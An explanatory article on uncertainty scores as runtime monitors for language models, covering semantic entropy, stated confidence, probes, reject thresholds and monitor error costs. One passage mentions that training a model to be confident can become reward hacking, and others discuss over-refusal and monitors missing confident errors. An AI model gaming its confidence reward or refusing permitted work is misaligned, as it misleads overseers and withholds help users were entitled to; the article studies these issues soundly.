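# Uncertainty metrics as runtime controls in deployed AI systems

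## What uncertainty scores measure and what a monitor does with them

An uncertainty score is a number assigned to one output of an AI system that should be higher when the output is more likely to be wrong. Researchers developed these scores to study and compare systems. Developers now also use them in monitors, which are rules that check the score of each answer while a system runs. When the score crosses a threshold, the monitor adds a warning, withholds the answer or sends the question to a person. The main application is to language models, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because their wrong answers are often as fluent as their right ones and readers cannot tell them apart by style. Several quite different numbers are called uncertainty, and the errors a monitor can catch depend on which of them it uses.

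### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks. At 0 it always takes the most likely token, and at higher settings it takes less likely ones more often. Since every token depends on those before it, a different choice early on can change the whole answer.

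Setting the temperature to 0 often doesn't remove the variation. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post for the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He ran the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because the server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds up rounded numbers. This creates tiny rounding differences, which sometimes change which token is chosen. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists four places where variation can enter: the wording of the input, the model's parameters, the token probabilities and the drawing procedure. Asking one model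 an identical question ten times doesn't vary the wording or the parameters.

A model's wrong answers often differ between attempts, though differing answers are not always wrong, as the Feynman case shows. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods that a model produces. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January on three attempts. The real date is in autumn. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so a model that has rarely seen a particular birthday in its training data can only produce a plausible date. By their analysis, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong immediately after that training.

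In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" for an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, in that another random draw would have changed it. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They distinguish confabulations from errors that a model repeats every time, such as a common misconception in its training data. Resampling exposes confabulations but does little to catch these repeated errors.

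### Four families of score

The scores that take the least computation use the token probabilities that the model has already produced. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, but longer answers then score lower. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, while twenty give 0.12, even though every token had the same probability. The usual correction is to take the geometric mean, which is 0.9 in both cases. Farquhar and colleagues use the equivalent average of log-probabilities and acknowledge that the practice has some empirical success but "little theoretical justification". Other versions take the lowest single probability in the answer, or measure how widely the probability is spread over the alternatives at each position. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, point out that such scores add no delay or cost because they need no second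 answer, but that many commercial interfaces do not provide the probabilities.

A deeper problem with token probabilities is that they mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the phrasing. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are the same answer to a question about France, but a model that divides its probability among them appears uncertain. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives this mixing as one reason why older methods, made for systems that choose from a fixed list of outputs, do not carry over to language models.

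The second family of scores measures how well the model's answers agree when the system asks it the same question several times. The simplest score is the share of extra answers that exactly match the original, which works for a number or a multiple-choice letter but fails for sentences. Comparing the words more loosely helps with paraphrase, but it can also match answers that look similar and mean different things, such as "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D".

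Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues brought to wide notice in *Nature* the next year, compares meanings instead. The computation has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, at temperature 1.
2. Sort the answers into clusters with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a second language model makes that judgment. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) sets out the procedure, a new answer joins an existing cluster if it passes this two-way test against a member, and otherwise starts a cluster of its own.
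3. Compute the entropy of the clusters, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of a cluster. If the token probabilities are unavailable, p is simply the cluster's share of the sampled answers.

Suppose ten answers fall into clusters of 7, 2 and 1. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the three terms of the sum are about 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23. The semantic entropy is therefore about 0.80 nats, the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms. The entropy is 0 when all ten answers have the same meaning, because they form a single cluster with p equal to 1, and it reaches its maximum of ln 10, or about 2.30, when all ten meanings differ. Bouchard and Chauhan divide the entropy by this maximum and subtract the result from one, which turns 0.80 into a confidence of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1.

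The score of 0.80 applies to the whole question. An answer in the cluster of seven gets the same score as the one that matches no other, though it is presumably more likely to be right. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), a software package from the American healthcare company CVS Health, therefore offers the option of returning an answer from the most probable cluster.

The result also depends on how the answers are grouped by meaning. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method counted two meanings and wrongly reported a confabulation. Longer texts need extra steps. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, sampled three new answers to each question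 and averaged the entropies.

Comparing answers costs money. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers make up to 45 pairs, each of which must be checked in both directions. There are also newer scores of the same kind as semantic entropy. Ou and colleagues compared 21 scores on models including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3, and the best overall were two agreement scores that don't assign each answer to a single meaning group. Both start from the similarity of every pair of answers. One averages how close each answer is to the rest, and the other gives a continuous estimate of how many meanings are present. The ranking of the other methods varied by task.

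The third family is the confidence the model states in words. The system either prompts the model for an answer and a percentage, or looks for hedges such as "probably" and converts them into probabilities. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tests both forms alongside token probabilities and repeated sampling. Stated confidence needs one call to the model and no access to its inner workings. Because it resembles a probability, it can also be checked for calibration. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence.

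Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, made that check on eleven models in a preregistered study. Each model gave a probability for every option on multiple-choice questions, and the researchers rescaled any sets that did not add up to 1. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier, but calibration still varies among newer ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several models a quiz about charts, with 102 graded answers each. Anthropic's Fable 5 was right on 97% and stated an average confidence of 89 out of 100, while Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro was right on 84% and stated 98. The test is small and comes from a single company, and its averages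 don't show whether stated confidence drops on the wrong answers, which matters most for a monitor.

Small models' stated confidence barely drops when they are wrong. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work by Cacioli in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. An intermediate method is to show the model its own answer, ask whether that answer is true or false, and use the probability of the token "True" as the score instead of a stated number. Another variant is to put the question to a different model, which acts as a judge.

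For the fourth family, a developer trains a classifier, or probe, on the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to each token. The developer collects questions with known answers, records the activations while the model responds, marks each response right or wrong, and fits the probe to predict the mark. Farquhar and colleagues use a plain logistic regression on the model's final hidden state. Once trained, a probe takes very little compute to run, and it can pick up information that isn't in the model's text. On the same questions where the confidence stated by Cacioli's small models was useless, probes still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

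Probes need access to the model's internals, which outside customers of a closed model do not have, and they need training examples that the model gets wrong. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains that if the model has memorised the training questions or can answer them all easily, the examples contain no wrong answers and the probe never learns what an uncertain state looks like. This problem gets worse as models improve, because questions they get wrong become harder to find. A probe can also lose accuracy when users ask about things unlike its training questions, whereas semantic entropy does not need such a training set.

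### From a number to an action

Any of these scores can be used to assess a model after the fact or to monitor it while it runs. Assessment is the older use. A researcher runs a model on a thousand questions, grades the answers against a key, and checks whether the uncertain answers were the wrong ones. A monitor uses the score because it has no key. Bouchard and colleagues observe that people who use a deployed system seldom have the correct answer when the model produces its own. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the change from assessment to monitoring as one from a diagnosis attached to finished text to a signal inside the system's working loop.

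A monitor uses almost the same arithmetic as an evaluation. Bouchard and Chauhan predict a hallucination if the confidence is below a threshold τ. Semantic entropy rises with uncertainty, so a monitor using it acts on scores above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6 nats, it would act on the 7–2–1 question above but not on an 8–2 split, which scores 0.50. A researcher can average a score's performance over all possible thresholds, as Farquhar and colleagues do with a measure that tracks the accuracy of the remaining answers as the system declines more questions. But a deployed monitor runs at one threshold, its operating point, and a good average does not guarantee good results there. A misleading score on one question also changes an evaluation's summary figure only slightly, whereas in a running system it means that someone receives a bad answer or doesn't receive a good one.

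What the monitor does after the threshold is a separate choice. From mildest to strongest, it can:

1. Log the score and deliver the answer unchanged, so that staff can study the pattern later.
2. Flag the answer, which means to deliver it with a warning.
3. Ask the user a question, or look for more evidence with a search, before answering.
4. Escalate the case to a person or a stronger system.
5. Withhold the answer.
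6. Stop the whole task. This matters mostly for agents, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions and do not just reply.

In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues envisaged systems using uncertainty scores to issue a warning, run a search or withhold an answer. Proposals from industry usually involve escalation to a person. *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, from the certification company DNV, suggests sending uncertain cases to human experts. Bouchard and Chauhan argue that people cannot check every output of a large system but could check the least certain ones. Some monitors act before the user sees anything. Zhang and colleagues describe a code-generation method that measures uncertainty at the start of each new line and switches to step-by-step reasoning only when uncertainty is high.

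*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises the work on semantic entropy, an uncertainty metric, and calls the method "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". Farquhar and colleagues had tested it on trivia, life-science questions, school arithmetic and short biographies, without patients, doctors or a fixed threshold.

### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 850 right, and a monitor withholds the 200 answers with the highest uncertainty.

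| | Delivered | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 750 | 100 (false alarms) | 850 |
| Wrong answers | 50 (missed errors) | 100 (caught errors) | 150 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Coverage is the share of questions for which the system delivers an answer, here 80%. Selective risk is the error rate among the delivered answers. Here it is 50 out of 800, or 6.25%, down from 15% without the monitor. A false alarm is a good answer that the monitor acts on, and a missed error is a bad answer that it lets through.

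The false alarms are 12% of the right answers but half of everything the monitor withheld, so how common they look depends on the denominator. Selective risk means little without coverage, because a monitor can lower the risk by withholding almost every answer. If the monitor flags answers instead of withholding them, coverage stays at 100% and the benefit depends on what readers do with the warning. In a live system, nobody grades the withheld answers unless the operator arranges it, so false alarms can accumulate unnoticed.

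*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how language models decline to answer, collects about a dozen measures built from counts like these. One of them, effective reliability, subtracts the wrong answers from the right ones and divides by all questions. In the example it is 0.70 both with and without the monitor, because the monitor removed as many right answers as wrong ones. By this measure, the drop in the error rate from 15% to 6.25% is no improvement. The drop is worthwhile only where a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, as it would with a drug dose and probably would not with a film recommendation.

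### Doubt is not the same as refusal

A system abstains when it gives no answer, and it may do so for several unrelated reasons. Wen and colleagues group these into three categories: the question cannot be answered as asked, the model is not confident enough, or the request or reply conflicts with human values such as safety and privacy. The user may see a similar apology in all three cases.

Uncertainty scores carry almost no information about harm. A model might give the same instructions for making a poison ten times out of ten, with a semantic entropy of 0, but it should still refuse. A question about a minor scientist's birthday is harmless, but the model should admit that it does not know the answer. An uncertainty monitor therefore cannot replace a safety filter, and an operator who counts abstentions for doubt and for harm in one total cannot tell which kind is producing over-refusal,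 the withholding of answers that would have been correct and acceptable. The methods for detecting doubt and harm do overlap in one respect, which is that both can involve comparing replies. Wen and colleagues describe defences that change a few characters of a prompt and compare the replies, because a prompt written to trick the model often stops working when altered.

An ambiguous question can produce a high uncertainty score even when the model has good advice for each reading. DNV gives the example of a user who asks what to do about a pig stuck in a pipe, where "pig" could mean the animal or, in the oil industry, a pipeline inspection gauge. Ten samples might split between the two readings and produce a high entropy. Researchers call uncertainty that lies in the question or the data aleatoric, and call the model's own lack of knowledge epistemic. A monitor should handle the ambiguous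 question by asking the user to clarify, and the missing knowledge by running a search or consulting an expert. Semantic entropy alone does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, and Farquhar and colleagues do not distinguish them in their analysis. A monitor that uses only the total score therefore cannot choose between these responses.

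## The case for acting on uncertainty, and the case against

The argument for letting an uncertainty score control a running system starts from the fact that nobody has an answer key for grading live answers as they appear. Bouchard and Chauhan therefore argue that operators should score each answer at that moment. They add that reading a random sample by hand is unlikely to be enough in high-risk uses. A small sample leaves most answers unread, whereas every answer can be scored.

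Getting from there to a monitor that acts on the score takes four premises:

1. The score carries information about error, so that wrong answers tend to look more uncertain than right ones.
2. A threshold chosen beforehand still works in deployment.
3. Acting on the score prevents more harm than it causes.
4. The score stays informative once people and training processes respond to it.

A researcher who only wants to know where a model is weak can stop after the first. A monitor needs all four.

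### Who argues for what

Zhang and colleagues make the broadest case for control. An early mistake in a long chain of reasoning can derail everything after it, and a score produced only with the finished answer comes too late for the model to go back. An agent also needs the score before it decides whether to answer from memory or run a search. Yet they concede that current benchmarks mostly measure "estimation fidelity", meaning whether a score picks out wrong answers, and seldom measure "control utility", meaning whether acting on the score improves the system's performance. They also warn that control can amplify a mistake in the score. If a system takes a vote among several lines of reasoning and weights each vote by confidence, one badly overconfident line can outvote the correct ones.

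Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), at Meta and the Technical University of Munich, made an earlier and simpler case in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*. They tested the old idea that a classifier should decline to answer when unsure on Llama 2 models, and concluded that abstention might allow models to be used where mistakes have serious consequences.

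Most of the criticism concerns systems that act on the score alone. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of how different sources of uncertainty affect the scores, advises against using uncertainty "as a standalone signal for automated decision-making". It recommends combining the score with human oversight, retrieval or verification, especially when the input is ambiguous. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), which tests scores on agents that use software tools, warns that using a score as a safety gate without validating it on the specific model and domain could give operators false assurance.

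Other researchers accept the uncertainty score but object to how systems use it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) criticizes deployed systems for mostly rejecting uncertain outputs, a strategy it calls conservative. It argues that systems should identify which kind of uncertainty they face and then reduce it. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large Language Model Agents* (Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that agents should ask follow-up questions and describe their uncertainty in words, because a number alone doesn't show what the agent is unsure about.

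Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *From Calibration to Collaboration*, reviewed 40 methods meant to help people decide when to trust a model. They argue that researchers should test whether these methods lead people to make better decisions, and that hardly any do. They leave autonomous agents out of scope and grant that the standard metrics may already work for selective prediction, in which a model answers only when it is confident enough. Their criticism therefore applies far more to warnings and displayed confidence figures than to automatic withholding.

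These works disagree about how much an uncertainty score should determine what a system does, though none argues for running a system without one. Once someone assigns a numerical loss to each kind of mistake, part of that question has an exact answer.

### When withholding pays

Chow derived the rule for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), and researchers still call declining to answer the "reject option".

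Suppose that delivering a wrong answer costs L, withholding an answer costs d, and delivering a right answer costs nothing. Let p be the probability that the answer is right. Delivering then costs (1 − p)L on average, while withholding costs d either way. The system should withhold when (1 − p)L is greater than d, which is the same as

p < 1 − d/L.

If the loss is 10 for a wrong answer (L = 10) and 1 for withholding an answer (d = 1), the confidence threshold for answering is 0.90. The system should withhold an answer with an 85% chance of being right, because a 15% chance of losing 10 is worse than a certain loss of 1. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. It is 0.50 if an error is twice as bad as withholding, and 0.99 if it is a hundred times as bad.

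Recent studies of language models use the same rule but score outcomes differently. Song, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, score a system that answers questions from hospital records. A right answer earns 1 point, a withheld one 0, and a wrong one loses λ points, so the confidence threshold for answering is λ/(1 + λ). They use penalties of 1, 4 and 9, which give thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The highest penalty is equivalent to the example above, because withholding scores 1 point less than a right answer and a wrong answer scores 10 points less. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, sets penalties of 0 for sending a help-desk ticket to the right team, 1 for having a person sort it and 5 for sending it to the wrong team, which puts the threshold at 0.80. Gupta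 acknowledges that this ratio is an assumption, and every conclusion about deployment depends on it.

Withholding is only one of the available actions. Suppose the system can instead flag an answer for review, that each review costs r, and that reviewers catch a share q of the errors. Flagging removes q(1 − p)L of expected loss and adds r. It beats plain delivery when q(1 − p)L exceeds r, or when p < 1 − r/(qL). With r = 0.5 and q = 0.8, the cut is about 0.94. The expected costs of the three actions are then:

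| Chance of being right | Deliver | Flag | Withhold | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 1.00 | Deliver |
| 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 1.00 | Flag |
| 0.85 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Flag |
| 0.60 | 4.00 | 1.30 | 1.00 | Withhold |

When review is available, an answer with a 92% chance of being right should be flagged rather than withheld. The same is true of an answer with an 85% chance, which the simple rule would withhold. Withholding has the lowest expected loss only when the chance is below 75%, so an operator with competent reviewers should withhold far fewer answers than one without them.

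This depends heavily on how many errors the reviewers catch. If they catch a fifth instead of four fifths, flagging doesn't have the lowest expected loss at any probability, and the operator is left to choose between delivering and withholding. The calculation also assumes that reviewers never reject a right answer.

### The rule needs real probabilities

In the formula, p is a probability, but most uncertainty scores are not probabilities. A semantic entropy of 0.80 nats cannot be used as p, and neither can a stated confidence of 90% from a model that is right 70% of the time when it states that confidence. Song and colleagues write that the rule is "only optimal for honest probabilities", so they first recalibrate their scores. They use a set of graded answers to replace each raw score with an estimate of how often answers with similar scores were right.

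Gupta's study gives an example of what happens without this step. One of its systems is a word-frequency classifier that reports a probability for each ticket. Given the costs, Chow's formula puts the cut at 0.80. But of the five cuts Gupta tried on the raw scores, 0.60 had the lowest cost, at 0.461 per ticket against 0.537 at 0.80. The classifier was probably underconfident, so that a raw score of 0.60 meant roughly an 80% chance of being right. An operator who applied Chow's formula to the raw scores would have sent far too many tickets to people. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed more generally that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors.

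A system can act on uncertainty without exact estimates of it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that the system only has to determine which side of the threshold an answer falls on. With a threshold of 0.80, mistaking a score of 0.88 for 0.96 doesn't change the decision.

An operator may also be unable to weigh errors against rejections. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that this happens when the two are measured in different units, such as harm to a patient and minutes of a nurse's time. The operator can instead fix a maximum error rate for delivered answers and deliver as many as possible, or fix the share to deliver and make the error rate as low as possible. They prove that the best policy in both cases has the same form as when the operator can weigh errors against rejections,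 which is to deliver the answers with the lowest expected loss, up to some threshold. A score that ranks answers correctly is enough, provided that the operator has graded examples for setting the threshold. Choosing a maximum error rate, such as 2%, still implicitly sets how much an error counts relative to a rejection.

### Confident errors and empty scores

The premise that scores carry information about errors has the most support. Bouchard and Chauhan tested it with Gemini 1.0 Pro on questions people had typed into Google. The model answered 28% of them correctly. Among the answers that scored above 0.6 on the best agreement measure, 63% were correct.

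The same result shows the main weakness of the premise, because more than a third of the answers that passed were still wrong. An uncertainty score cannot detect a model's confident errors. *Improving LLM Reliability through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection* (2026) makes this objection to systems that refuse to answer when uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold, since an answer below the threshold may be neither safe nor correct.

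Some scores contain no information about which answers are right. When Gupta gave GPT-4o-mini a few examples and asked it to sort tickets, it reported a confidence of exactly 1 for every ticket and was right on 46% of them. Recalibration turned each 1 into 0.48, which is close to the actual accuracy, but the score was still the same for every ticket, so no threshold could separate the right answers from the wrong ones. A low calibration error is therefore poor evidence that a monitor will work, because recalibration can correct the level of a score but hardly changes its ranking. Scores can also be misleading. For the agents in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, some scores tended to rate failed runs as safer than successful ones.

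The case for monitors holds even though they miss confident errors, because Chow's rule doesn't require a monitor to catch every error. One that catches a third of them with little overhead can be worth running. But because confident errors go unflagged, operators can't treat an unflagged answer as a checked one.

Tomani and colleagues also make the bolder claim that uncertainty can reveal unsafe replies. On models trained with human feedback and attacked with adversarial prompts, abstaining when uncertainty was high filtered out between 70% and 99% of the unsafe responses. This is an exception to the rule that a model's uncertainty doesn't indicate whether its reply is harmful. A plausible reason is that such models refuse with very low uncertainty, so an unsafe reply produced by an attack stands out as more uncertain. If so, the method depends on the refusal training.

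### A threshold outside the test set

An operator picks a threshold using graded questions and then applies it to ungraded ones. If the two sets differ, the same threshold can correspond to a different accuracy. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to every answer, and the test set is half easy questions, of which it gets 99% right, and half hard ones, of which it gets 81% right. The model is perfectly calibrated on that test set. If users then ask mostly hard questions, only about 81% of the answers will be right, though the model still assigns each one 90% confidence. At L = 10 and d = 1, the system should withhold nearly all of these answers.

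Matta, Naphade and Zou argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that calibration is an insufficient test, partly because the result depends on which questions the evaluator chose. The questions in common use also differ greatly from what users ask. Of the 22 benchmarks that Devic and colleagues found in at least two of the 40 papers they reviewed, 17 test factual question answering or common sense. They cite a study of real chatbot conversations in which only 6.3% of the queries were factual questions. Nineteen of the methods they reviewed learn parameters from data, and the papers tested what happens when the questions change for only 10 of them.

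*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) points out that a company hosting a model may also alter its weights or the way it runs without changing its public name. A threshold tuned in March may therefore apply to a different model in June. The study has a model break a question into parts and rate its confidence before answering. It calls its thresholds "empirical operating points, not literal probabilities" and leaves open whether they transfer to other subjects.

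Defenders have two replies. The first is to validate the threshold separately for each deployment, as *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* recommends. This works, but it requires graded answers from the live system, and developers use a score because they lack those answers. A modest, regularly refreshed sample would be enough, which is manageable, but needing one at all weakens the argument that monitors can work without graded answers. The second reply is to choose the threshold by a procedure with a statistical guarantee, though the guarantee holds only under certain conditions.

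### What acting on the score costs

Tomani and colleagues found that withholding the 25% most uncertain answers raised a Llama 2 model's accuracy on a trivia benchmark from 84.4% to 92.6%. For every 1,000 questions, the model withheld 250 answers, of which about 100 were wrong and 150 right. Whether this helps users depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a withheld one. If a wrong answer does 10 units of harm and a withheld one does 1, withholding prevents about 1,000 units and causes 250. If a wrong answer does only 2 units, withholding prevents about 200 and still causes 250, so users would be better off without the monitor.

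Critics say that withholding an answer is often the wrong response even when the uncertainty score is right. Zhang and colleagues describe abstention as simple and robust, but potentially too conservative and very sensitive to the choice of threshold. Even with a perfect score, a system must withhold a minimum share of answers to reach a given error rate, and with real scores it also withholds many good ones. If the user's question is ambiguous, asking one clarifying question may take the user a few seconds and save the answer. In the terms of Chow's rule, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues are asking for more actions to choose from, each with its own penalty.

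At high stakes, following the rule can also mean not using the system at all. In Song and colleagues' hospital-records study, 54% of the answers delivered by the best agent, running on GPT-4o, were correct. With the lowest penalty for errors, adding a monitor raised accuracy to 69% but reduced the share of questions answered from 84% to 55%. With the two higher penalties, the monitored agent delivered few or no answers. At the highest penalty it scored +0.03 per question, the same as a system that refused every question and much better than the −3.02 it scored without a monitor. Song and colleagues interpret this as the monitor correctly rejecting all of their agents as not good enough for the job.

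Gupta got a similar result with help-desk tickets. At the 0.80 cutoff, seven of eight language-model set-ups would have passed every ticket to a person, and the eighth would have handled 19 out of 1,000. The most accurate set-up was right less than half the time, while a small model trained on the tickets was right 88% of the time. Gupta concludes that "abstention does not repair a weak classifier". The models in both studies are small or old by late-2026 standards, and stronger ones would reach the cutoff more often.

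Instead of relying on an outside monitor, a developer can tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer and let it decide whether to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested this by varying the penalty stated in the prompt. The models kept giving wrong answers even when the penalty for an error was far larger than the reward for a right answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) summarises the experiment and adds that the models abstained about equally often whatever the penalty, while applying a threshold to their stated confidence afterwards improved the total score. This is perhaps the best argument for a separate monitor, because a one-line rule outside the model could use information in the stated confidence that the models failed to use when deciding whether to answer.

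### When people and training respond

An uncertainty score that finds errors may stop doing so once developers rely on it. Training a model to raise its confidence, for example, may not make it more accurate. Zhang and colleagues describe methods that reward a model for being confident. Some of these have improved the model's reasoning, but they warn that overconfidence can become a form of reward hacking, in which training raises the reward without improving the quality it was meant to measure. Ordinary training seems less damaging. Tomani and colleagues found that human-feedback training made Llama 2 more confident and its answers less varied, yet the scores still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. That training did not target the score, so the result is little evidence of what would happen if a developer optimised against a monitor directly.

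Uncertainty controls also change how people behave. *Why Don't You Know?* raises the possibility that better uncertainty estimates, or misread ones, could make users trust wrong answers more. An answer without a warning may look approved when it has only passed a threshold. In hospitals, the opposite has already happened. Devic and colleagues report that a sepsis-detection tool from the American health-software company Epic performed poorly in use, and that clinicians and nurses came to trust it so little that they tried to keep it out of their decisions. In the flagging formula, both reactions lower q, the share of errors that review catches, and an improvement in the score's AUROC would not reveal that loss.

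A more accurate probability does not always help the person reading it. Devic and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did better with advice whose confidence was deliberately uncalibrated than with calibrated advice. They propose comparing three groups on a real task: people with no AI advice, people with advice alone, and people with advice and an uncertainty estimate. The difference in performance between the last two groups measures the estimate's value. To the objection that such trials are slower and more expensive than benchmarks, they answer that deploying a tool that loses its users' trust costs more. That answer is strong for a flag, which is useful only through its effect on a reader. For a monitor that withholds answers automatically, most of the evidence can come from graded answers, and a trial is useful mainly to learn what users do when they get no answer.

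## How well uncertainty scores find errors

The first premise is that wrong answers tend to look more uncertain than right ones. Researchers usually test it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A score with no information about errors has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every wrong answer above every right one has an AUROC of 1. The better scores reach an AUROC of roughly 0.75 to 0.9 on trivia questions, so the premise holds there. The evidence is less encouraging about which errors a score misses and how it behaves at the threshold where the monitor runs, both of which an operator also needs to know.

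### Why agreement proves less than disagreement

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, giving one answer seven times, another twice and a third once. If the question has only one right answer, at least three of the ten responses are wrong. With a split of 4, 3 and 3, at least six are wrong. Disagreement therefore sets a minimum for the model's error rate on that question, which can be calculated without knowing the right answer. This reasoning fails if the question is ambiguous, because each reading may have its own right answer, or if the method splits one answer into two groups, as it did with "1998" and "1 October 1998".

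Agreement among a model's answers does not guarantee any minimum accuracy. If all ten answers have the same meaning, all ten are right or all ten are wrong, and asking again shows only how consistently the model gives that answer. A model that learned a false date from its training data can repeat it ten times and get a semantic entropy of 0, the same score as when it correctly names the capital of France each time.

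Agreement is still some evidence of truth, because guesses seldom match when there are many possible answers, such as the 365 possible dates for a birthday. Matching guesses are common when there are fewer options. If a model doesn't know the answer to a yes-or-no question but has a 90% chance of saying "yes" each time, it will say "yes" ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions several times. It is always right on 700, gives the same wrong answer every time on 100, and gives a different wrong answer each time on the other 200. Semantic entropy is then 0 for the first 800 questions and higher for the other 200. A monitor that withholds every answer with an entropy above 0 removes those 200 errors, but 100 of the 800 answers it delivers (12.5%) are still wrong. Because all 800 have the same score, a stricter threshold would withhold them all.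 The AUROC of 0.83 (counting ties as half) looks respectable, but an operator who needs an error rate of 5% cannot achieve it with this score and still deliver any answers.

The 100 remaining mistakes are confident errors, meaning wrong answers with uncertainty scores in the safe range. How much they matter depends on how common they are in real models.

### Confident errors in four small models

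In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested how well semantic entropy finds errors in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions without the multiple-choice options). Each model answered each question once at a temperature of 0.1, and a language model graded that answer. Each model also gave ten more answers per question at a temperature of 1, which the researchers used to compute semantic entropy.

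They compared semantic entropy with a correctness probe, a logistic regression on the model's activations just before it writes the first token of its answer. The probe therefore estimates whether the answer will be right before there is an answer. The researchers trained it on 70% of the questions, used 15% to set thresholds, and kept 15%, or about 150 questions, for the test. They also tried a combined score, from a second logistic regression that takes the entropy and the probe's output as its two inputs. On TriviaQA, the AUROCs were:

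| Model | Share of answers right | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.3% | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6% | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 71.5% | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

Semantic entropy detected errors better than the probe for Llama and Ministral, but worse for Qwen. Because there were few test questions, each figure has a standard deviation of about 0.02 to 0.05, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The two scores were only moderately correlated (between 0.34 and 0.54, where 1 means identical rankings), which suggests that they respond to partly different signs of error.

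For Qwen, a substantial share of TriviaQA questions had a semantic entropy at or near 0, and this group contained both right and wrong answers, which no entropy threshold can separate. The probe gave the same questions a wide range of risk scores, often higher for the wrong answers. This may be because the probe can learn from graded answers which kinds of questions the model tends to get wrong, even when the model's answers to a question never vary.

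Confident errors limit how safe a monitor can be. Ministral got about half of the BioASQ questions wrong, and no entropy-based score brought the error rate among delivered answers below 15% unless the monitor withheld nearly every answer. Phillips and colleagues call this limit a risk floor. When they set the threshold for a stricter target, the error rate on the test questions stayed well above that target. Scores that included the probe had a lower floor and kept error rates closer to the targets.

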